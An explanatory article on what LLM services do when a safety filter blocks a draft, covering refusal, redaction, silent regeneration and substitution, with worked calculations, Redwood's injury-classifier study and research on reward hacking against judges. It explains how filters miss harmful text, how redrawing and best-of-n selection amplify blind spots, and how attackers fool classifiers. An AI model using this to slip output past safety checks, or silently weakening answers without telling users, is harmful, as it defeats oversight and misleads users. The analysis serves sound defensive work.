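# Silent regeneration or visible refusal when a safety check fails

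## What a system can do when a safety check fails

Companies that offer large language models (programs that write text in reply to requests) to the public usually also run a filter, called a safety check, safety classifier or guardrail. The filter passes or blocks text according to a policy on matters such as weapons, self-harm or private data. Text that the model has produced but the user has not yet seen is a draft. When the filter blocks a draft, the system can tell the user that it won't answer, which is a visible refusal. It can also discard the draft and generate new ones until one passes, without telling the user, which is silent regeneration. The choice affects how much harmful text gets through and how much anyone, including the user, can find out about it afterwards.

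### From request to delivery

Suppose a parent asks a health chatbot how much paracetamol is dangerous for a two-year-old. The question first goes through an input check. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes this process for developers who run models on Amazon's cloud. The system compares the request with each policy the developer has switched on, and if the request violates one, the user gets a message that the developer wrote in advance. If the request passes, the model drafts a response, which goes through an output check. The user gets the draft unaltered if it passes, and otherwise gets either the prewritten message or the draft with its sensitive details masked. The developer pays for the model's work even if the draft is blocked, so if a system writes five drafts to deliver one, the developer pays for all five.

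The paracetamol question is hard to filter because a useful answer has to mention a toxic dose, and so does an answer to someone planning an overdose. A filter's miss rate is the share of harmful drafts it passes, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless drafts it blocks. Developers can usually lower a given filter's miss rate by making it stricter, but this raises its false alarm rate.

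*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) reports that a recent filter missed 4.9% of 813 harmful answers. It also wrongly flagged 4.5% of the harmless answers in a separate test set full of wording that overlaps with dangerous requests. That second figure probably overstates the false alarm rate in everyday use. But everyday traffic is mostly harmless, so even a much lower rate can mean that most of the drafts a filter blocks are harmless.

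A second draft can pass where the first failed because language models generate text partly at random. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model then computes the next set of probabilities from the text so far, so one different draw in the first sentence can change the whole answer. One draft for the parent opens with a figure in milligrams, and another opens with advice to ring a poison line. Developers can also set the software to always take the most probable token. The same request then yields nearly the same draft each time, so a retry is pointless unless the instructions change.

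### Five responses to a block

Users have the least to guess about when a refusal is visible. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a refusal on its API, which other companies' programs use to call its Claude models, normally comes with a short explanation and a label for the policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio". The developer decides how much of that the user sees. The team behind GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, considered telling users which check an answer had failed, but settled on a single general message as a deadline for a live pilot approached, according to its decision record, *Output guardrails* (2024).

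In a disclosed fallback, another model answers the request and the user is told about the switch. Anthropic lets developers route a declined request to a second Claude model, and the response then identifies the model that wrote it and marks the point of handover. But this notice goes to the developer, so if the developer's app displays only the text, the user won't know that the switch happened.

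Redaction keeps the draft and removes the offending part. Tools differ in whether the reader can see that something was removed. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes masking that replaces a person's name with a tag such as {NAME}, which makes the removal visible. Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions*, the manual page for a toolkit that checks model output, gives an example in which the "fix" setting turns "damn you!" into "you!" with no sign of the removal.

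With silent regeneration, the user sees only one finished answer, perhaps after a longer wait. To get a new draft, the system may send the model the same request again or change the request first. Guardrails AI's "reask" setting changes it by sending the model an error message that explains what was wrong with the draft. The developer decides how many times to repeat this.

Silent substitution means switching models or weakening the answer after a safety check fails, without telling the user. The controversies over ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 concern this practice. A regenerated draft is still the same model's attempt at the same task, but a substituted answer may be deliberately worse, and the user will blame the model or the question for the poor quality.

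The table shows who can see what, assuming the provider runs the filter and logs what it blocks.

| Response | User | Developer building on the model | Provider | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible refusal | The refusal, sometimes a reason | The refusal, often with a category | The request, any draft and the filter's verdict | Refusals, which test requests can count |
| Disclosed fallback | An answer, plus the notice if the developer passes it on | Which model answered, and what triggered the switch | Both attempts | The switch, wherever the notice appears |
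| Redaction | A marked gap or a seamless cut | The edited text, and the original if the tool reports it | Both versions | Marked gaps, without their contents |
| Silent regeneration | The draft that passed | The draft that passed, unless the provider reports the others | Every draft | The draft that passed, unless the provider opens its logs |
| Silent substitution | An answer that looks ordinary | The same, unless the provider reports the change | The change and its trigger | At most a drop in quality over many test requests |

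Developers who run their own filter on top of a rented model are in the provider's position for that filter. They see every draft, while the company that supplies the model sees only a series of similar requests.

### Why streaming gets in the way

Regeneration stays silent only if the user has not started reading the answer. Many chatbots stream their answers, showing words as the model produces them. Kavumba and colleagues describe two options for developers: hold the answer back until the check finishes, which makes the user wait, or show the text immediately and risk displaying unsafe words before the check is done.

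Suppliers have chosen different defaults. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* recommends its default, no streaming, for high-assurance uses and warns that violating text may briefly appear when streaming is on. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default in which the system buffers and checks each portion of the answer before releasing it. Developers can switch to a faster mode that blocks only what comes after the violation. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* describes a riskier default, in which the user receives 200 tokens, roughly a long paragraph, before the system checks them. If the check fails, the stream stops with an error message.

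Once text has appeared on screen, a system can only withdraw it in full view. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became known for this in January 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that when asked about Tiananmen Square, it began typing out an account of the 1989 massacre, then replaced it with a stock line saying the topic was beyond its scope. The German broadcaster DW saw the same thing happen to an answer on Taiwan's legal status, seconds after it appeared. These deletions showed users that a filter existed and roughly what set it off. If DeepSeek had held its answers back for a few seconds, users would have seen only a bland reply.

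Checking an answer portion by portion is a compromise that allows some silent regeneration. The system can replace the portion it is still holding, as long as the new text follows on from what the user already has. This works only if the filter fires in time. In 2.5% of the harmful answers, the filter that Kavumba and colleagues tested fired only after the end of the sentence in which the harm began.

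In Anthropic's interface, whether users see an interrupted draft can depend solely on whether the answer is streamed. Suppose a filter stops a Claude model halfway through an answer and the developer has set up a fallback model. According to Anthropic, if the answer is streaming, the text already sent stays in place and the second model continues from there. If it isn't streaming, the response omits the partial draft and the second model starts over. The abandoned attempt is then recorded only in the usage record, which developers can read and users normally can't.

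### From LaMDA to a settings menu

Redrawing was common practice before most people had used a chatbot built on a large language model. Google built it into LaMDA, a family of models for open-ended conversation. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) describe a base version that randomly sampled 16 candidate replies for each turn and sent the one with the highest score, based on the reply's probability and length. They then trained the model to rate its own candidates. The finished system dropped every candidate whose predicted safety fell below a threshold, ranked the rest for quality, and sent the top reply to the user. In the ranking, "makes sense in context" counted three times as much as "specific" or "interesting". Using one model to both write and rate replies saved computing time, because it had already processed the conversation before rating them.

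LaMDA generated its candidate responses first and filtered them afterwards. In the more familiar method, the system generates a new draft each time one is blocked. This is a form of rejection sampling, which means generating complete drafts and discarding those that fail a test until one passes. *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (Deng, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, called rejection sampling the most common strategy for responses that a detector finds unsafe. It also listed reranking, in which a system scores several drafts and sends the best, and small edits to the offending words. Some chatbots gave canned replies or suggested changing the subject, which the survey criticized for putting users off even though it prevents harm.

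By 2026 a developer could choose among these responses within a single tool. Netresearch's *ADR-085* (2026) is a design record for an extension that connects language models to the web publishing system TYPO3. Each check returns one of five verdicts: allow, redact, retry, require approval or deny. On "retry", the extension asks the model for a new draft and checks it, with a limit of one retry. "Require approval" raises a signal that a developer can route to a human reviewer. Streamed answers bypass the checks.

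The first version of this design redacted secrets such as passwords only after another component had saved the full response to a 24-hour cache, so the cache held text that the user never saw. Netresearch moved the check ahead of the storage step a day later.

### The case for each side

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for redrawing in *SafeSpec*. They point out that safety scores for a half-finished answer are noisy, so a system that stops and refuses whenever a score falls below a threshold will turn away people with harmless questions and discard any useful reasoning in the draft. They also argue that jailbreaks, prompts worded to get round a model's safety training, make harmful continuations more likely but rarely remove the safe ones. As long as a safe continuation has some chance of coming up, more draws raise the odds of finding at least one. On this view, the system should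 write a second draft for the parent with the paracetamol question, and that draft would probably be good.

A weakness in the argument is that the formula Xu and colleagues use counts a continuation as safe if their own classifier scores it above the threshold. More draws therefore raise the odds of finding text that the classifier passes, including harmful text of a kind it regularly misses. Redrawing also does little when the request itself triggers a filter. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, sending a refused request to the same model again usually brings another refusal.

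A refusal ends the search and is more dependable than regeneration. *RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses both. It replaces the model's answer with a fixed refusal if the request looks harmful, and has the model try again with extra guidance if it has refused a request that looks harmless. The replacement always produces a refusal, whatever the model does, but the retry can fail even when the system has judged the request correctly, because the model may refuse again or return nothing.

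The choice also affects what the parent learns. A regenerated answer might leave out the dose and talk about keeping medicines on a high shelf. It would pass the check, and the parent would have no way of knowing that an earlier draft had contained the dose. A refusal is less pleasant to receive, but it makes clear that the chatbot won't help and that the parent needs to call someone. If the filter was wrong, though, the parent loses an answer that was ready to send. *Output guardrails*, by the GOV.UK Chat team, says the rate of false alarms would need particular attention once the service was live.

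People who want the harmful answer also learn from a refusal. They can reword the request and try again, so when the system stops looking for an answer that passes the check, they may continue the search themselves. Anthropic evidently expects this. In some categories, including biology, it charges for a refused request even when the model has written nothing, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It limits that charge to categories where it measures few false alarms, presumably so that people with harmless questions seldom pay for the filter's mistakes.

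## How regeneration changes what reaches the user: a worked calculation

Every redraw gives the filter another chance to make a mistake. How much that matters depends on the request, and three numbers are enough to work it out. For a given prompt, let b be the chance that a draft is harmful, m the filter's miss rate and f its false alarm rate. A draft passes if it is harmful and the filter misses it, or if it is harmless and the filter raises no false alarm. The pass rate is therefore

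a = bm + (1 − b)(1 − f)

If the system refuses at the first block, harm reaches the user only when the single draft is harmful and the filter misses it, which has probability bm. A system that redraws writes a second draft with probability 1 − a, a third with probability (1 − a)², and so on. Each draft it writes has the same chance, bm, of carrying harm to the user. If the system stops after k drafts, the chances add up to

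bm × [1 + (1 − a) + … + (1 − a)ᵏ⁻¹] = bm × [1 − (1 − a)ᵏ] / a

Without a cap, (1 − a)ᵏ shrinks to zero and the chance becomes bm/a. The factor that multiplies bm is also the average number of drafts the system writes per request, so on any one prompt harm grows in proportion to what the developer spends on drafting. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the corresponding formula for the chance that the user gets a correct answer when an imperfect checker picks among the drafts.

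### An ordinary prompt and a dangerous one

We assume a filter with a miss rate of m = 0.05, about what Kavumba and colleagues measured, and a false alarm rate of f = 0.02, which we set below theirs to suit everyday traffic. We also assume that 1 in 100 drafts is harmful for an ordinary prompt, and 9 in 10 are for a dangerous prompt, such as a jailbreak that usually works on the model. The harmless tenth may include refusals by the model itself.

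| Prompt | Outcome | Refuse at first block | Up to 2 drafts | Up to 3 drafts | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (b = 0.01) | Harm delivered | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| | Refusal | 2.9% | 0.09% | 0.003% | 0% |
| Dangerous (b = 0.9) | Harm delivered | 4.5% | 8.4% | 11.7% | 31.5% |
| | Refusal | 85.7% | 73.4% | 62.9% | 0% |
| Every draft harmful (b = 1) | Harm delivered | 5% | 9.8% | 14.3% | 100% |
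| | Refusal | 95% | 90.2% | 85.7% | 0% |

On the ordinary prompt, regenerating leaves the harm rate at 0.05% to two decimal places, and a single retry removes nearly all the refusals. About two thirds of those refusals were false alarms. In the rest, the filter correctly flagged the draft, but the next one would almost certainly have been fine.

On the dangerous prompt, a harmful response is seven times as likely to reach the user with unlimited redrawing as with refusal at the first block. When every draft is harmful, unlimited redrawing always sends a harmful one, because the system keeps writing drafts, 20 on average, until the filter misses one.

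On the dangerous prompt, 31.5% of delivered answers are harmful whether the system refuses after one failed draft or regenerates until a draft passes. Refusing protects people because the system then answers only 14% of the time.

In a small experiment, Watts and Sokol (2024), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, gave a customer service chatbot a password to protect and repeatedly attacked it with one prompt that sometimes worked. Six language-model checkers voted on each draft, and four votes against it triggered a new one. The chatbot wrote 1,137 drafts to get 1,000 approved, and 32 of the approved answers were unsafe, or 3.2%. If the system had refused at the first block, 2.8% of attempts would have delivered an unsafe answer. The gap is small because the checkers blocked only 12% of the drafts, and it would be larger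 on prompts where they block most of what the model writes.

### A block is evidence about the prompt

The type of prompt isn't known in advance, but a block is strong evidence that the prompt is dangerous. The filter blocks 85.7% of drafts for the dangerous prompt and 2.9% for the ordinary one, so a block is about 29 times as likely if the prompt is dangerous.

Suppose 1% of prompts are dangerous and the rest are ordinary, so the odds that a prompt is dangerous start at 1 to 99. Each block multiplies those odds by 29, which raises the chance that the prompt is dangerous to about 23% after one block, 90% after two, and more than 99% after three. A system that keeps redrawing therefore makes most of its later attempts on dangerous prompts, where a mistake is most likely.

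The next table follows 100,000 requests with that mix through successive drafts.

| Draft | Requests that get this far | Safe answers delivered | Harmful answers delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 96,148 | 95 |
| 2 | 3,758 | 2,898 | 40 |
| 3 | 819 | 154 | 33 |
| 4 | 632 | 64 | 28 |

One retry adds 2,898 safe answers and 40 harmful ones, a ratio of 72 to 1. A second retry adds nearly as many harmful answers but only about a twentieth as many safe ones, so its ratio is below 5 to 1. A cap of one retry therefore makes sense for any developer who thinks a harmful answer is between 5 and 72 times as bad as a lost safe one.

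That range covers many products, but not all. If the harm is help with a biological weapon, 72 is far too low, and the system should refuse at the first block. The range also depends on the share of prompts that are dangerous. If only 0.1% are, a cap of one retry is right for ratios between about 27 and 530.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in code. They had models write up to 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. They submitted the first program that passed the basic tests, then checked it with a much larger set of hidden tests. Although each attempt was independent, the share of passing programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. This happened because models solved the easy tasks within a few tries, which left the hard tasks, where a passing program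 was more likely to be wrong.

They also found that when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best cap was five drafts or fewer for all four models they examined. When errors were harmful enough, the best number of drafts was zero. In the example above, that happens when a harmful answer does about 1,000 times as much harm as a good answer does good, so a developer who thinks a harmful answer is worse than that shouldn't offer the service with this filter.

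*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a story generator that redraws a completion up to 100 times if a filter rejects it. The filter rejected about 25% of random snippets but 50–60% of the completions proposed during redrawing, presumably in part because prompts that tend to produce rejected completions are redrawn more often.

### What plain redrawing does to a blind spot

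Unlimited redrawing multiplies the probability of every passing text by 1/a, where a is the probability that a draft passes, and reduces the probability of every blocked text to zero. A passing text that has probability p on any one draft reaches the user with probability p + (1 − a)p + (1 − a)²p + …, which equals p/a.

Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, prove that of all the ways to make every output pass a filter, this one stays closest to the model's original behaviour. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of the new probabilities to the old ones. Since the ratio is 1/a for every text that can still appear, the divergence is log(1/a), which in natural logarithms is 0.03 for the ordinary prompt and 1.9 for the dangerous one.

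Suppose the filter regularly misses overdose instructions that give the amount in teaspoons, and that 1% of the drafts for the dangerous prompt take this form and pass. Unlimited redrawing multiplies their share by seven, so 7% of users get one. The share of harmless passing drafts also grows sevenfold, so redrawing doesn't favour the teaspoon instructions over them. According to *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025), conditioning on a rule in this way is the only method that preserves the relative probabilities of everything the rule allows.

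Capping the number of drafts limits this growth. With at most k drafts, no text can become more than k times as likely as it was on a single draft, so allowing one retry can at most double the chance that a bad reply the check misses reaches the user. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) builds a formal guarantee on similar reasoning, for systems such as a health chatbot that must stay on its subject. The method compares how likely each draft is under the chatbot with how likely it is under a small model trained only on suitable text. If the gap is too large, the system redraws up to T times and then abstains. The paper proves an upper limit on the chance of any particular unwanted reply, whatever the attacker types. This limit is proportional to T, so each extra attempt weakens the guarantee.

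The distance log(1/a) is a poor measure of danger by itself because it measures how far the output has moved but not where. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes this point about methods that optimise against an imperfect scorer, including training and selection among outputs. The behaviour a method favours depends on where the scorer's errors lie.

### Picking the draft with the best score

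Many filters score each draft and pass it if the score falls on the right side of a threshold. A developer could instead use the full score by generating n drafts and sending the one the filter rates safest. This method, called best-of-n selection, has a very different effect from plain redrawing when the filter has blind spots.

Suppose that 1% of drafts for the ordinary prompt are harmful, but the filter rates them as perfectly safe, above every other draft. This is a much worse blind spot than in the earlier example. Plain redrawing raises their share from 1% to 1.03%. Best-of-n sends one of them whenever at least one turns up, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That probability is 15% with 16 drafts and 47% with 64, and it approaches 100% as n grows.

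*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) expresses this in terms of rank. Best-of-n depends only on how the scorer orders the drafts and, as n grows, almost entirely on the top of that order. A scorer can be accurate on average and still get the top wrong.

Systems such as LaMDA apply a safety threshold first and then rank the remaining drafts for quality. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) show that the filter lets through some unsafe drafts and the ranking may then place them above safe ones. Suppose 1% of all drafts are unsafe but pass the filter and outscore every safe draft. The system then sends an unsafe draft at least 63% of the time when it generates 100 drafts, and at least 99% of the time when it generates 500. Their proof covers cases where the average errors of both the filter and the ranker are arbitrarily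 small. A less greedy selection rule limits how much the ranking can amplify the filter's mistakes, but it can't remove unsafe drafts that have passed the filter.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that under common conditions true quality rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction once as n grows. In experiments with small models, they observed quality rise and then fall. They compare this pattern to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually the one who overestimated the item most. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall, along with a more cautious selection rule whose results kept improving as n grew.

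Gui and colleagues found the problem to be rarer than the theory might suggest. They tested 13 scorers on five kinds of task, for 65 combinations, with 32 answers per prompt. The top-ranked answers were worse than average in only six combinations, all in code generation. With one scorer, correctness peaked at two drafts and fell 5.9 percentage points by 32. With another, correctness fell from the first extra draft, and the loss reached 17 points. These experiments measured correctness, and nobody was trying to fool the scorers. People do try to fool safety filters, so the rarity is only mildly reassuring.

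### Showing the model the complaint

An informed retry, such as Guardrails AI's "reask" setting, tells the model what the filter objected to. This changes the odds for the next draft. Write b′ for the new chance that it is harmful and m′ for the new chance that the filter misses it if so. With one retry, the chance of harm becomes

bm + (1 − a) b′m′

For the dangerous prompt, a plain retry gives 8.4%. If the complaint works as intended, so that only 30% of second drafts are harmful and the filter misses them as rarely as before, the total falls to 5.8%. But if 50% of second drafts are harmful, and the model has also learned which wording to avoid so that the filter misses 20% of them, the total rises to 13.1%, even though the model writes far fewer harmful drafts. These numbers are invented, but in general an informed retry is safer than a plain one only if b′m′ is smaller than bm. A developer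 would therefore need to measure both how often second drafts are harmful and how often the filter misses them. The block rate isn't enough, because it falls in both cases.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence for the bad case. GPT-3.5 revised college application essays over five rounds, while a second copy of the model acted as judge, giving feedback and scores. The judge's scores rose well above those of human readers, who thought the essays got worse in the last round. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller and the human scores were still rising at the end.

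When the same GPT-3.5 judge was given one essay at a time, without the earlier drafts, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the writer and the judge were given different amounts of the history. This suggests a simple precaution of giving the filter only the new draft, without the earlier attempts and complaints. These models are old, and scoring essays is very different from judging safety, so the precaution needs testing on current systems.

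Newer agents still have this problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving system that overfitted to its judge's phrasing. A revision with no real content raised the score without breaking any rule. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (2025) warns of a similar effect when a system keeps its highest-scoring drafts in view while writing new ones. If the scorer is wrong, the system keeps the drafts that exploit the scorer's errors and uses them as examples for the next attempt.

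### Where the assumptions fail

The formulas assume that drafts for the same prompt are independent. This is reasonable for plain redraws unless the developer has turned the randomness down. Informed retries break the assumption by design.

Assuming the same miss rate for every prompt is harder to defend. Suppose the 5% average combines two groups of dangerous prompts: nine tenths on which the filter never misses, and one tenth on which it misses half the harmful drafts. Refusing at the first block still lets harm through 4.5% of the time on average. Unlimited redrawing now lets it through 8.2% of the time instead of 31.5%, so the simple calculation overstated the average harm. But all of that harm comes from the weak tenth, where unlimited redrawing delivers a harmful response 82% of the time. An attacker who finds one of those prompts will keep using it, which makes the average a poor measure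 of the risk.

Adding more checkers doesn't necessarily help, because the same draft can fool most of them. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of one judge's verdict raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of hard science questions, the same change cut that rate by a quarter.

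Watts and Sokol encountered this when they predicted how often their chatbot would fail. They forecast a failure rate of 2.2% when they assumed all bad drafts were equally likely to fool a checker, and 4.2% when they gave each sampled draft its own chance of doing so. The observed rate was 3.2%, halfway between the two.

Some harmless prompts are also blocked repeatedly, which makes repeated blocks weaker evidence of danger. Suppose 1% of prompts are like the parent's paracetamol question, harmless but with 90% of drafts blocked by the filter, while another 1% are dangerous and the rest are ordinary. After two blocks, the chance that the prompt is dangerous is now 45%, half the earlier figure. It still makes sense to stop after one retry, since the filter would block most further drafts for the parent too, but two blocks don't justify treating the parent as a probable attacker.

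The miss rate also depends on which model writes the drafts, because better models make mistakes that are harder to catch. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval and found that the basic tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o. A good result on a small sample also may not hold on a larger one. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge tuned to agree with human labels 80% of the time on 15 directories of code agreed only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories. A developer who sets a retry cap from measured error rates has to measure them again, on realistic prompts, whenever the model behind the filter changes.

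## A story generator that redraws until its filter is satisfied

Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, built its story generator with the 100-draft cap in 2022 and measured how much harm still got through. The system reads three sentences of a story and has to add a fourth in which no one is injured. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to find out whether training could make a system almost always avoid one kind of catastrophe. They used injuries as a stand-in for catastrophe because ordinary people can recognise them.

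The drafts came from GPT-Neo, a language model the team had trained further on an archive of fan fiction. The filter, a smaller model, estimated the probability that each draft contained a new injury. The system discarded any draft that scored above a set threshold and drew another. If all 100 drafts failed, the system output nothing.

### A very strict filter

More than 100 people labelled examples for the filter, though 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. A sentence counted as injurious if it introduced harm at least as bad as a bruise or a cut to a living person or animal, or revealed that a known injury was worse than it had seemed. Illness and death counted too. Labellers could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and the team treated "unsure" as "yes" in training to make the filter more cautious.

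The team trained four versions of the filter, each on 166,210 labelled snippets. One was a baseline, and the other three had successively more adversarial training, which uses examples people devised to fool earlier versions.

To set the threshold, the team had contractors choose the better sentence from pairs of unfiltered ones, and used these choices to work out how much each possible threshold would reduce quality. The team then chose the strictest threshold at which it could be confident that readers would prefer the filtered sentence at least 48% of the time, where 50% means no loss. This was about 0.002, so the filter blocked any draft it gave more than roughly a 0.2% chance of injury.

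The team then tested all four versions on 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The baseline missed two of them and raised false alarms on 25.5% of the harmless snippets. The other versions missed two or three, with false alarm rates between 24.5% and 27.8%. When readers compared filtered with unfiltered sentences on 5,000 prompts, they preferred the filtered ones just over 49% of the time, counting each tie as half a preference.

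A false alarm rate of 25% would ruin a product that refuses at the first block, because it would turn away more than a quarter of all requests, nearly all of them harmless. With redrawing, a false alarm usually means generating one more draft. A developer who redraws can therefore use a much stricter filter than one who refuses, and the stricter filter may prevent far more harm than the redrawing adds. A calculation that holds the filter fixed leaves out this argument for regeneration.

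### Counting the failures that remain

The test snippets were single drafts, so the two misses don't directly show how often the whole system fails. The paper's appendix estimates this with a "rejection sampling failure rate", the share of the system's final outputs that contain an injury. Ziegler explained why this needs a separate measure in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022). For some prompts, the system may have to draw 20 drafts before one passes. These prompts give the filter the most chances to err, but they rarely appear among the accepted test snippets because the filter accepts so few of their drafts.

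The team corrected for this by weighting each accepted snippet by one divided by its prompt's pass rate, estimated from 100 more drafts. If the filter passes 1 draft in 20 for a prompt, an accepted snippet from that prompt gets a weight of 20. The failure rate is the total weight of the misses divided by the total weight of all accepted snippets. It was 3.0 in 100,000 for the baseline filter and 2.2 in 100,000 for the version with the most adversarial training. The difference means little because the confidence intervals run from zero to 7.0 and from zero to 5.6, respectively.

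The formula bm/a gives nearly the same answer. Two misses in 100,033 drafts, divided by a pass rate of about 0.73, is 2.7 in 100,000. If the system had refused at the first block, about 2 requests in 100,000 would have produced an injury, so redrawing added about one per 100,000. With no filter, roughly 2,400 requests in 100,000 would have produced an injury.

These figures could easily be too low. The total weight of the accepted snippets is close to the number of snippets in the test set, so a rate of 3.0 in 100,000 means the two misses have a combined weight of about 3. No weight can be below 1, so neither miss can have come from a prompt where the filter passes much less than half the drafts. If one had come from a prompt where 1 draft in 50 passes, the estimate would have been above 50 in 100,000. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that, because they found so few misses, they had probably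 failed to catch a small number that would have carried a lot of weight.

The four filters missed four distinct snippets in total. The researchers judged only one of these clearly injurious, a line implying that a character had died. Another mentioned someone's "past life".

### Where the rejected drafts come from

A few hard prompts are enough to explain why the filter's block rate rose from about 25% on random snippets to 50–60% during redrawing. Suppose the filter passes 76% of drafts on 99 out of 100 prompts and none on the last one. If the system writes one draft per prompt, the filter blocks about 25% of them. If it redraws blocked drafts, the 99 easy prompts take about 130 drafts in total and the hard one takes 100, all blocked, so the filter blocks 57% of all drafts.

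The paper lists about 30 prompts from the final quality test for which one of the filters rejected every draft. In some, an injury was almost unavoidable, such as when a minotaur was charging at the narrator or a ladder was toppling with three characters on it. Others were harmless, such as a potion recipe, a fishing trip and an encyclopedia-style passage about eye colour. The system returned nothing for any of them, and the team counted each as a loss in the quality comparison. A user would have seen the same empty result in either case, with no way to tell whether the problem was in the story or the filter.

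### People looking for failures

At 3 failures in 100,000, someone checking outputs at random would read about 33,000 before finding an injury. People using a software tool needed 13 minutes on average to fool the baseline filter, and 26 minutes after the filter's adversarial training. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44. These people could write the final sentence themselves, so the times measure how easy it was to find the filter's blind spots. Getting the generator to write such a sentence might take longer.

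Redwood soon became more cautious about the project. Ziegler told AXRP that the results were "a little bit disappointing". A month later he published a retrospective, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, under his username, dmz (2022). He wrote that the project had fallen well short of its target and that Redwood's original announcement had been too positive. Adversarial training hadn't reduced the random failure rate or eliminated the flagrant failures. After the paper came out, a colleague spent about 40 minutes constructing a sentence in which a character unmistakably dies. The filter gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, well under the threshold.

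The retrospective also casts doubt on the doubled attack times. dmz suspected that the filter had partly learned to recognise the style of the attack examples, which would make it stricter on those but no better elsewhere. It hadn't learned even that style well. When the team raised the threshold to an ordinary 50%, the filter classified more than 99% of the attack examples it hadn't trained on as harmless.

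Some of this is due to the filter's age and size. It had 304 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is tiny by current standards, and it often failed because it didn't understand the sentence. A modern filter would probably do much better on the same stories. But I expect the gap between random failures and deliberately induced ones to remain, because random testing rarely tries the inputs an attacker would look for.

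### Why stories suit redrawing

Almost any three sentences of fiction can continue without anyone getting hurt. An attacker can miss, someone can walk in, or the scene can cut to the next morning, so a filter can reject half the drafts and still leave plenty of good ones. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Ziegler for AXRP, contrasted this with the board game Go, where a player must keep to a narrow range of moves to win. Ziegler agreed that the freedom had made it easier to maintain quality. He guessed that on tasks with less freedom, such as writing a story that must reach a particular ending, a filter this strict would noticeably reduce quality.

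Even for stories, the test was fairly easy, because readers judged only one new sentence at a time. Ziegler expected a whole story written this way to become "kind of boring".

It also matters that nobody relies on a discarded sentence in a story. If the system drops a draft in which the knight loses a hand and sends one in which the knight escapes, it hasn't misled the reader about anything. The parent asking about paracetamol is worse off, because a draft that passes the check by leaving out the dose can't replace one that gives it.

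### Checkers that vote

Redwood got its low miss rate from a single filter with a very strict threshold, while Watts and Sokol tried to get a low miss rate by combining many mediocre checkers. Before running their test on the chatbot with a password to protect, they had the model write 50 replies to the attack prompt, and 11 of those replies gave something away. They then had 50 copies of a checker judge each reply. A single checker approved 18.4% of the bad replies and 95.3% of the good ones.

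If the checkers err independently, a bad reply gets through 8% of the time under the rule in their main test, which blocked a reply when four of the six checkers objected. If one objection were enough to block, a bad reply would get through about 1 time in 26,000, and 75% of good replies would still pass. As with the stories, redrawing makes the stricter rule practical, because the system can replace the good replies it blocks.

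However, each check cost 1.41 times as much as writing a reply. Watts and Sokol estimated that the best combinations of panel size and voting rule would cut the failure rate to 0.2% at 7.7 times the cost of an unchecked chatbot, and to one in a trillion at 41 times. Their more conservative estimate for reaching one in a trillion is about 160 times the cost.

Fifty drafts are too few to support a figure of one in a trillion. Suppose that 1 draft in 1,000 reveals the password in a form that every checker always approves. A sample of 50 would include such a draft only 5% of the time, so the estimates would probably not account for it. About 78% of drafts are good, so even if the checkers caught every other bad draft, roughly 1 approved draft in 780 would still reveal the password, however many checkers voted. Stricter voting would make this slightly worse, because it would reject more good drafts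 but none of these leaks.

The checkers quite likely shared a blind spot, because they were copies of one model and differed only in their random draws. Using different models may not fix this, since they tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap across models, and overlap more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with a different kind of automated judge. The language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by one judge of the other kind, even when their instructions warned them about its known weaknesses.

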